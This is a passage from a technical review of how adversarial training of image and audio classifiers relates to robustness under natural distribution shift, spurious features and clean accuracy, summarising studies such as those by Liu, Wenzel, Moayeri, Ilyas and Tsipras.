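Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and natural robustness trade off within an architecture, except in the ViT family of vision transformers. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's average over ten test sets from 35.8 to 39.1. They suggest that attacks served as data augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. But the gain again came mostly on test sets that change the style of images. ViT-B improved from 32.8% to 50.7% on ImageNet-R and from 23.7% to 35.7% on sketches, but fell from 13.2% to 12.7% on ObjectNet and from 11.4% to 8.9% on ImageNet-A.

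### Why robustness to edited images failed to transfer

Natural distribution shifts change what the photographs show, whereas an attack inside a norm ball changes only the pixel values of a given photograph. A chair may lie on its side, a familiar object may appear in an unusual room, or a different group of people may choose which photographs to include. Such shifts usually alter most pixels by far more than ε, the radius of the ball, so the guarantee for changes inside the ball doesn't apply. Any benefit has to come from what the network learns during adversarial training.

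An adversarially trained network learns to rely less on fine detail, as the experiments on corruptions showed. Liu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet when they measured the narrowest band of low frequencies that each network needed to classify an image correctly. The average on their scale was 32.1 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 22.8 for an adversarially trained one. A sketch of a dog keeps the outline but loses the fur, so a network that depends less on texture has an advantage. Photographing the dog from behind changes the outline, and ignoring texture doesn't help with that. This explanation matches the pattern of gains and losses, but no one has tested it by changing a network's use of texture while holding everything else fixed.

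Adversarial training also leaves in place some causes of failure under natural shift, such as reliance on a background that happens to predict the label. A small perturbation cannot turn a beach into a meadow, so training against such perturbations does little to reduce the network's reliance on the beach.

### Two studies beyond ImageNet

Croce and colleagues reported a seemingly more favourable result. They took the robust CIFAR-10 models from their leaderboard and measured plain accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly drawn test set, and CINIC-10, whose images come from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on both.

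Croce and colleagues add that higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy, and they did not subtract the effect of clean accuracy. Models with higher robust accuracy may therefore do better under shift just because they are better classifiers overall. The correlation is also mainly among robust models, and all the highly robust ones had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary models. It may help someone choose among robust models, but it doesn't show that adversarial training improves accuracy under shift. Croce and colleagues consider their conclusions to be in qualitative agreement with those of Taori and colleagues.

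Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, corrected for clean accuracy on a much wider range of data. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, on new tasks ranging from drawings and car interiors to camera traps and tumour slides. This gave 172 pairs of datasets, each with one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution dataset. For each network they recorded error on clean data, under two sizes of ℓ2 attack, under 17 corruptions and on the shifted data.

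Attack error and corruption error both correlated strongly with error on shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues tested whether these two measures helped predict that error beyond clean accuracy alone.

1. For each pair of datasets, fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy.
2. Subtract the prediction from each network's actual shifted accuracy.
3. Rank the networks by what remains and compare this with their ranking on the attack or corruption test.

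After this correction, attack error added little or no information, and corruption error added only a little. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated measurements, gave a similar result. One factor covered errors on clean, attacked and corrupted images, and a separate factor appeared only in the measurements on shifted data. The best predictor of accuracy on a shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets. However, attack error correlated strongly with corruption error, so an attack test may still be informative about robustness to synthetic corruption.

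These networks were all fine-tuned without adversarial attacks, though some used image augmentation. Their error rates under attack therefore reflect differences among undefended models. The study provides strong evidence against using an attack score to choose among such models, but little evidence about the effect of adversarial training.

### Where the datasets matter

Taori and colleagues and Wenzel and colleagues agree that clean accuracy is the best single in-distribution guide to accuracy under natural shift, and that synthetic tests add little to it. They differ on how regular the relation is. The ImageNet shifts mostly give neat lines. Across the 172 pairs, Wenzel and colleagues found four patterns:

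- Accuracy rose together on both datasets, as for networks trained on clip art and tested on sketches.
- Networks with nearly identical clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, as from sketches to photographs.
- Shifted accuracy stayed close to zero whatever the clean accuracy, as from infographics to quick drawings.
- The two accuracies had no clear relation, as between two camera-trap locations.

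They never found that higher clean accuracy systematically came with lower shifted accuracy, so improving clean accuracy remained a sensible strategy. But effective robustness is measured as distance from a trend, so it means little where the trend is weak. Two networks with 99% clean accuracy and shifted accuracies of 40% and 70% do differ in robustness, but we would learn little about either by comparing it with the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts at 99%.

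Corruption scores were more predictive for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches and simulations, and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. Averaging over shifts can hide such differences.

### Bird recordings as contrary evidence

The clearest case of adversarial training helping under a natural shift comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise bird species from recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. They then tested the networks on seven collections of continuous field recordings from fixed sensors, where the calls of different species overlap with one another and with wind and other noise.

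The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image-like grid of sound energy by time and frequency. The training method combines the usual loss on clean recordings, a penalty when the network's output changes under a small attack on the spectrogram, and small adversarial changes to the network's weights. The attack takes one gradient step with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

Performance is the mean average precision across species, which is high when the network ranks recordings containing each species above those without it. The table shows three of the seven collections and the mean over all seven.

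| Network and training | PER | UHH | NBP | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

AudioProtoPNet, which classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples, improved from 0.38 to 0.42, a relative gain of 10.5%. ConvNeXt gained 7.9%. The largest gains came on PER, a noisy collection with many overlapping calls. These results used attacks that raise the classification loss. Attacks that disrupt the network's internal representation gave smaller average gains, 2.6% for ConvNeXt and 7.9% for AudioProtoPNet.

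Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each collection lies from its training data. Larger shifts tended to go with larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.43 for the attacks that raise the loss and 0.75 for the attacks on representations. With only seven collections, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

These are gains in relative robustness. Effective robustness cannot be calculated because the test collections all consist of field recordings, and the method may have improved bird classification in general rather than robustness to the shift in particular. That would still matter to ecologists, who need accuracy on field recordings, but it would be weaker evidence for a link between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift.

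### What might explain the difference

The most plausible explanation is the kind of shift. Field recordings differ from the training recordings in background noise, microphones and overlapping sounds, while a robin's song keeps much of its structure. This shift is closer to the noise corruptions on which adversarial training helped image models than to a change in viewpoint. Spectrograms also lack some of the variation that makes photographs difficult, such as objects seen from behind.

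Attack size probably explains less. The spectrogram values are standardised, so a radius of 0.1 is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 is similar, at about 0.07 standard deviations, because pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the validation recordings, AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.49 to 0.59 at each of the radii 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so the result did not depend on choosing the radius carefully. However, the single-step attack is weaker than the multi-step PGD attacks common in image training, and the method keeps the loss on clean recordings in the objective, both of which make a large loss of clean performance less likely.

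The adversarially trained networks remained easy to attack, so it is doubtful that adversarial robustness caused the improvement. On the robustness score used by Heinrich and colleagues, 1 means an attack does no damage. Against PGD at a radius of 0.01, AudioProtoPNet's score rose only from 0.03 to 0.15. At 0.05, half the training radius, every network scored below 0.01. Training against attacks may have worked here as a form of augmentation or regularisation, as Liu and colleagues suggested for ViT. The changes to the weights could also be responsible, because the ordinary networks were trained without either the changes or the attacks. Training separately with each component, and with random noise in place of attacks, would help identify the cause.

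The bird networks also started from a low baseline, which left room for improvement. On NBP, where ordinary training already reached 0.68, adversarial training added almost nothing. But it also added nothing on UHH, where the baseline was about 0.25, so a low baseline doesn't guarantee a gain. Heinrich and colleagues tested two networks with the same backbone and caution that the benefits may not carry over to other kinds of audio.

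### Models pretrained on web-scale data

Models trained on images and captions from the web perform well on many natural shifts without any defence against attacks. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images with their captions. It can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, with no training on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of CLIP on clean ImageNet images, on natural shifts and under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255.

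| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard image size | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 87.8% | not reported |
| CLIP, larger image size | 76.6% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 0% |
| TeCoA, hardened CLIP | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 74.4% | 42.5% |
| FARE, hardened CLIP | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP, attacked throughout pretraining | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 60.0% |

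A model can do very well under natural shift and have no measurable adversarial robustness. The CLIP model that takes larger images classified 77.5% of ImageNet-A correctly, while the ordinary ResNet-152 that Liu and colleagues tested classified 6.4% correctly, despite slightly higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 89.1% and the ResNet scored 40.5%. But under attack, CLIP scored zero on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets that Wang and colleagues tried.

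Earlier tests support the same conclusion. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), the undefended model had the best clean accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet but failed completely under attack at both radii tested. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more vulnerable to attacks than standard models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

CLIP's 400 million training images came from the web and probably include many paintings, sketches and odd viewpoints, so ImageNet-R may be much less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. CLIP's advantage may come from training on more kinds of images rather than from any special ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Either way, the improvement comes from the data, which is consistent with the exception that Taori and colleagues found.

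### What happens when developers harden these models

TeCoA and FARE start from the standard-size CLIP model and add a short stage of adversarial training on ImageNet images. TeCoA uses the class labels, while FARE uses the model's internal image features instead. In the versions shown, TeCoA lost 51 points on ImageNet-A and 29 on ObjectNet, which lower clean accuracy cannot explain because it lost less than one point on clean ImageNet images.

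Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models and also concluded that adversarial fine-tuning against synthetic perturbations doesn't generalise well to difficult natural images. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Both scores were lower than ordinary CLIP's, although accuracy on ImageNet was comparable. SigLIP2, another family pretrained on web data, did best overall.

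The attacks may not be the only cause, because hardening also moves the model from web data to the much narrower ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that the short training stage overfits to ImageNet. Comparing each hardened model with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same images without attacks would separate the two effects. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) avoids the narrow dataset by hardening CLIP on attacked web images and their captions. With a smaller CLIP model, the full method averaged 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% under attacks with a radius of 1/255, a quarter of the usual size for ImageNet.

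ΔCLIP uses attacks throughout the training of its image encoder, on about a billion web images. Wang and colleagues note that others had used them only in a short final stage because of the compute required. ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy under attack and scored 63.3% on ObjectNet and 91.3% on ImageNet-R, far above TeCoA and FARE on all three. A model can therefore have both high adversarial robustness and good performance under natural shift.

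The comparison doesn't show that adversarial training improved performance under shift, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models and learned from different images and captions. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a model of the same size trained on the same data without attacks. ΔCLIP trails undefended CLIP by 31 points on ImageNet-A and 8 on ObjectNet. But OpenCLIP, an undefended model trained on a different set of 400 million web images, scored 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP, so the choice of web data alone can produce a gap that large on ImageNet-A.

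## Spurious features and the effect of adversarial training on them

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small perturbation can change. Some of these features would also fail on shifted data, so avoiding them could improve robustness to both attacks and distribution shift. But a feature that small perturbations cannot change can still be spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on such features.

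### The common-cause hypothesis

Many researchers think networks fail under adversarial attack and distribution shift for the same reason, which is that they learn whatever features predict the label in training, and many of those features are fragile. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes many failures of deep networks as connected in this way. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) list vulnerability to adversarial attacks and domain shift, along with bias toward majority groups, among the effects of shortcuts, and hope for a single remedy.

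Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, make the most explicit argument that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability. They divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which is everything else. Content and style are independent overall but become correlated once the image is fixed, so a network can improve its predictions by fitting style. Attackers exploit that association. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from relying too much on spurious correlations. They tested their defence on attacked images, which doesn't show whether it helps under natural shift. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests backgrounds, colours and camera angles as possible sources of the vulnerability.

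If these accounts are right, adversarial training should make networks rely less on backgrounds. Testing this requires a more precise definition of a fragile feature.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, they distinguish:

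- ρ-useful feature: the average of y·f(x) over D is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0
- γ-robustly useful feature: the average over D of [ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0
- useful, non-robust feature: f is useful, but an attacker can push the second average below zero

Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A second pattern has averages and a standard deviation 30 times as large. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71, so nothing in ordinary training favors one over the other. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 lowers the large pattern's score to 0.59 and the faint pattern's to −2.83, which means the faint pattern now points to the wrong class.

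### Relabelled images and a "robust" dataset

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set whose labels look wrong to a person.

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
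4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of cats.

One objection is that the attack might slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and the network might learn from those. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that this can happen with random targets. In a second version of the dataset, the attack always targets the next class in a fixed order, which rules this out because the visible features then consistently point to the wrong label. A network that relied on them would fail the ordinary test, but the network trained on this version scored 43.7%.

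In the other central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the training image. They gave each adjusted image its training image's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted images without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

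| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| "Robust" dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data thus made a network considerably more robust, though much less so than adversarial training did. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on the relabelled data again learned to classify ordinary images, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. But the network trained on the "robust" dataset had only 2.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most successful attacks on that network still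 exploited non-robust features, so constructing the dataset had not removed those features.

Crawford and colleagues also show that some adversarial examples don't depend on features of the data. They checked whether an attack on one network also changed the predictions of four copies trained from different random starting points. Against an ordinary network, about 40% of successful attacks at 3/255 had little effect on the copies, so they probably exploited quirks of that network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist, and claim only that fixing them would not remove adversarial vulnerability.

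### Fragile under attack and fragile under shift

The non-robust features help classify new images from the same distribution, and neither experiment shows that they are spurious. A feature's robustness depends on what an attacker can do to it inside the perturbation set, whereas its spuriousness depends on whether it still predicts the label in other data. A feature can therefore be non-robust, spurious, both or neither, although *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms.

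| | Withstands small attacks | Reverses under small attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Still predicts the label after the shift | An animal's outline, in photographs from a new source | Faint patterns in relabelled CIFAR-10 images, tested on CIFAR-10.1 |
| Stops predicting the label after the shift | Water behind a waterbird | A compression trace common in one class |

The evidence that the faint patterns survive distribution shift comes from CIFAR-10.1, which is a mild shift. The networks trained on relabelled images scored 55% on it with random targets and 44% with the fixed order, higher than expected from their accuracy on the original test set. The patterns may still fail under larger shifts.

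Compression traces can be both spurious and fragile. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed the ImageNet training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting. The stronger the association, the more a ResNet-50 relied on the traces. A strong association lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same association. Stojnić and colleagues did not attack the networks, but a small perturbation could probably hide or imitate the traces, because they are largely invisible and adding blur during training made networks less sensitive to them.

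A background, by contrast, can be too large for an attacker to replace. Suppose water fills 60% of an ImageNet photograph, and replacing it with land would change every colour value there by 0.2. The ℓ2 size of that change is about 60, or 20 times a typical attack radius of 3. The attacker may still fool a network that recognises water by its fine ripples. Adversarial training would then push the network to recognise water by its broad colour instead, which is a more robust feature but still a spurious one.

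### Why a linear model shifts its weight to spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove that adversarial training can make a model rely on spurious features when ordinary training would not. In their setup, a number Y depends on core features plus noise. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core features are known. All features are normally distributed. A linear predictor with weights θ estimates Y, and an attacker may change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

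The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst squared error on one example is therefore

( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖q )²

Averaging over the data gives the adversarial loss, where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error:

(1 − 2/π)·σ² + ( √(2/π)·σ + ε‖θ‖q )²

Adversarial training therefore penalizes the size of the weights, and the attack norm determines how to measure that size. The size is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 attacks, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

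In the simplest case, one core feature equals Y and one spurious feature copies it exactly in the training data. A predictor can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or split it equally, (½, ½), and be perfectly accurate on clean data either way. Splitting the weight reduces the largest shift an attack can cause in the prediction from ε to 0.5ε under ℓ1 attacks and to 0.71ε under ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between the two features. Adversarial training against these attacks therefore favors the split. Under ℓ∞ attacks the largest shift stays at ε, because the attacker can change both features by the full ε.

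The relative scale of the features matters for ℓ∞ attacks. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, the weights (0, ⅓) also predict Y perfectly, and the largest shift an attack can cause in the prediction falls to ε/3, so ℓ∞ training gives the core feature no weight.

Relying on the spurious feature causes errors when its correlation with Y breaks. If the feature becomes independent of Y but keeps its variance, the core-only predictor still makes no errors, but the weights (½, ½) produce a mean squared error of half the variance of Y. The weights (0, ⅓) produce a mean squared error of twice the variance of Y, which is worse than always predicting the average of Y.

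Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features, whose correlation was imperfect. As ε grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training put more weight on the spurious features, while ℓ∞ training did so only after the researchers enlarged those features. The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object's shape and colour.

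### Tests on ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

Two tests place objects on new backgrounds. One of them, ImageNet-9, measures how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from an image of a random class instead of the same class. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations had a larger drop than ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

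The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this task. All ten ℓ2 adversarially trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

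In two further tests, they added noise to either the object or its surroundings. Networks trained on ℓ2 attacks became relatively less sensitive to the object in both tests. ℓ∞ training had this effect on a ten-class task but not on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They conjecture that the spurious features are smaller in scale with 1,000 classes because a smaller change is enough to make one class's background resemble another's.

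Lower clean accuracy could explain part of the wider gaps. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 classified 56.1% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier evidence that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Lower accuracy probably isn't the only cause, because the ℓ∞ networks lost about as much clean accuracy as the ℓ2 ones but had wider gaps less often. *Corner Cases* also cites a finding that training data affect a model's reliance on spurious features more than the training method does.

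The evidence from ObjectNet, whose images vary in background and viewpoint, is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet and found a lower ratio for adversarially trained networks, while the ratio for ImageNet-C stayed about constant. But the ObjectNet ratio also falls among ordinary networks as clean accuracy falls. Liu and colleagues' results give a ratio of 0.32 for an ordinary ConvNeXt-L and 0.26 for a less accurate ordinary ResNet-152. Taori and colleagues corrected for this trend and found that the ObjectNet accuracy of adversarially trained models was close to what their clean accuracy would predict.

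A final experiment tests the common-cause hypothesis from the other direction. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually reddish and the other five usually greenish, then trained networks on them without attacks. As the correlation between tint and class grew stronger, accuracy under attack on test images with the same tints rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on clean images. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, so small attacks could hardly hide it. Some spurious features therefore protect a network against attacks, as long as the test data preserve the correlation.

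### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

In further tests on a wider ResNet, a few ℓ∞ networks went against the general pattern and had smaller background gaps than the ordinary network. The linear theory could not explain this, because in it ordinary training puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study a model in which ordinary training already uses the spurious feature, because the core feature alone doesn't determine the label.

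Their data have two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and two groups of measurements, the core feature and the spurious feature. The core feature follows a normal distribution centred at yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred at yμ₂ with probability ζ and at −yμ₂ otherwise. At ζ = 0.5 the spurious feature is useless for predicting the label, and at ζ = 0.95 it matches the label as often as the backgrounds in Waterbirds do. A feature's separability is m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is its covariance, and a larger m makes the classes easier to tell apart.

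Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change with the network. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages.

1. Fit the most accurate linear classifier to clean data.
2. Move every training point by one step that makes this classifier less accurate, using a fixed budget ε.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the perturbed data.
4. Test both classifiers on clean data with ζ = 0.5, where the spurious feature no longer helps.

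They derive an equation for the second classifier's weights. The table gives its solutions for one-dimensional features with variance 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. "Relative weight" is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature.

| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Relative weight, clean → perturbed | Balanced test accuracy, clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 → 0.25 | 82.3% → 82.7% |
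| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 74.8% → 74.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 1.26 | 63.0% → 57.9% |

Perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation is moderate, as in the first row, or when the core feature is easier to separate, as in the third. They increase this reliance sharply when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. The gains in this example are much smaller than the largest loss.

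The average signal in each feature gives a rough explanation. The spurious feature's average for the positive class is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, which is 0.5 in the first row. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts 0.1 from each feature, so the spurious signal loses 20% and the core signal only 10%. In the last row, the spurious signal falls from 1.8 to 1.7, a loss of about 6%, while the core signal again loses 10%. Comparing these losses is unreliable in close cases such as the second row. The relative weight can also rise slightly when the correlation is moderate, as it does from 0.229 to 0.236 with μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.75.

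ℓ2 attacks produced no consistent benefit. They move each feature in proportion to the first classifier's weight on it, so they weaken the core feature most whenever the classifier relies mainly on it. In the first row's setting, an ℓ2 attack with a comparable budget raises the relative weight from 0.28 to 0.31.

Wang and colleagues checked the theory with linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. Full adversarial training gave similar results to the two-stage version. They ran no experiments on real images, where separability is hard to measure.

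### What to expect on a new dataset

Together, the two theories predict that adversarial training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks generally increases reliance on a spurious feature that is hard to perturb. ℓ∞ training should do the same when that feature nearly always matches the label and is larger or easier to separate than the core feature. It may reduce reliance when the spurious correlation is moderate or the core feature is easier to separate.

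Suppose a hospital trains a tumour classifier on scans from two machines, and 95% of the tumour images come from one of them. If the machines differ in overall brightness and the tumours are faint, both theories predict that adversarial training will make the classifier rely more on which machine took the scan. If only 60% of the tumour images come from that machine and the tumours are easy to see, ℓ∞ adversarial training may make the classifier rely less on the machine.

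Both theories use linear models, so they predict the direction of the effect but not its size. On Waterbirds, where the correlation is strong, four of the ten ℓ∞ networks did not have a wider gap than the ordinarily trained network. The hospital would need to collect test scans in which machine and diagnosis are unrelated, then use them to compare networks trained with and without attacks. Robust accuracy on the original mix of scans could rise just because the classifier had learned to recognise the machine.

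## Adversarial robustness and accuracy on ordinary test data

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on clean test images. On standard benchmarks, the average loss is about 4 to 14 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. Some researchers think the data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable, while others blame training methods and a shortage of training images. For photographs, the evidence better supports the second explanation, though nobody has yet trained a model that is both fully robust and as accurate as the best ordinary ones. Adding attacked images to the clean training images in the right way can even raise clean accuracy.

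### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
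- d weak features, which are independent normal values with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature alone gives 95%, so a classifier needs to use the weak features to exceed 95%.

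An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature of a positive example from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that averages these features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the reliable feature, whose value is −1 or +1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

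robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack gives a positive example the weak features of a negative one, while its reliable feature is usually still positive. The 5% of unattacked negative examples whose reliable feature is wrong look exactly the same. A classifier must give identical inputs the same label, so if it classifies the attacked positives correctly, it misclassifies these negatives. The factor is 19 because the attacked positives are 19 times as common as these negatives.

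Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that such an attack changes the true label. In the example, a typical attacked positive input is about 3.5 million times as likely to come from the negative class as from the positive one, so "negative" is the sensible answer. The trade-off arises because that answer is scored as an error. Benchmark attacks are meant to be too small to change the label, so the theorem applies to photographs only if small attacks can make one class statistically resemble another.

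Tsipras and colleagues reply that the mechanism could matter even where an accurate and robust classifier exists. Part of ordinary models' accuracy may come from useful but non-robust features, which adversarial training stops models from using. On handwritten digits, they found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one did not. Adding such pixels to an ordinary classifier's input raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

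### Whether real classes are far enough apart

A classifier can have zero robust error only if the classes are at least 2ε apart, as Pydi and Jog pointed out. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

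| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the largest change an attack may make. They prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands every attack smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An attack smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same.

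The theorem requires separation between all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that images close to another class are too rare to matter much. The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart. A dataset drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off is unavoidable in that task. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, while the attack radius is 0.06.

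The measurements rule out the simplest obstacle, near-identical benchmark images with different labels. They don't show that a network can learn the classifier in the proof, which requires information about every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues built demonstration networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, as evidence that networks can at least represent such classifiers. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees with them that the example of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't explain the observed trade-off, but doesn't conclude that a network can represent the true decision boundary.

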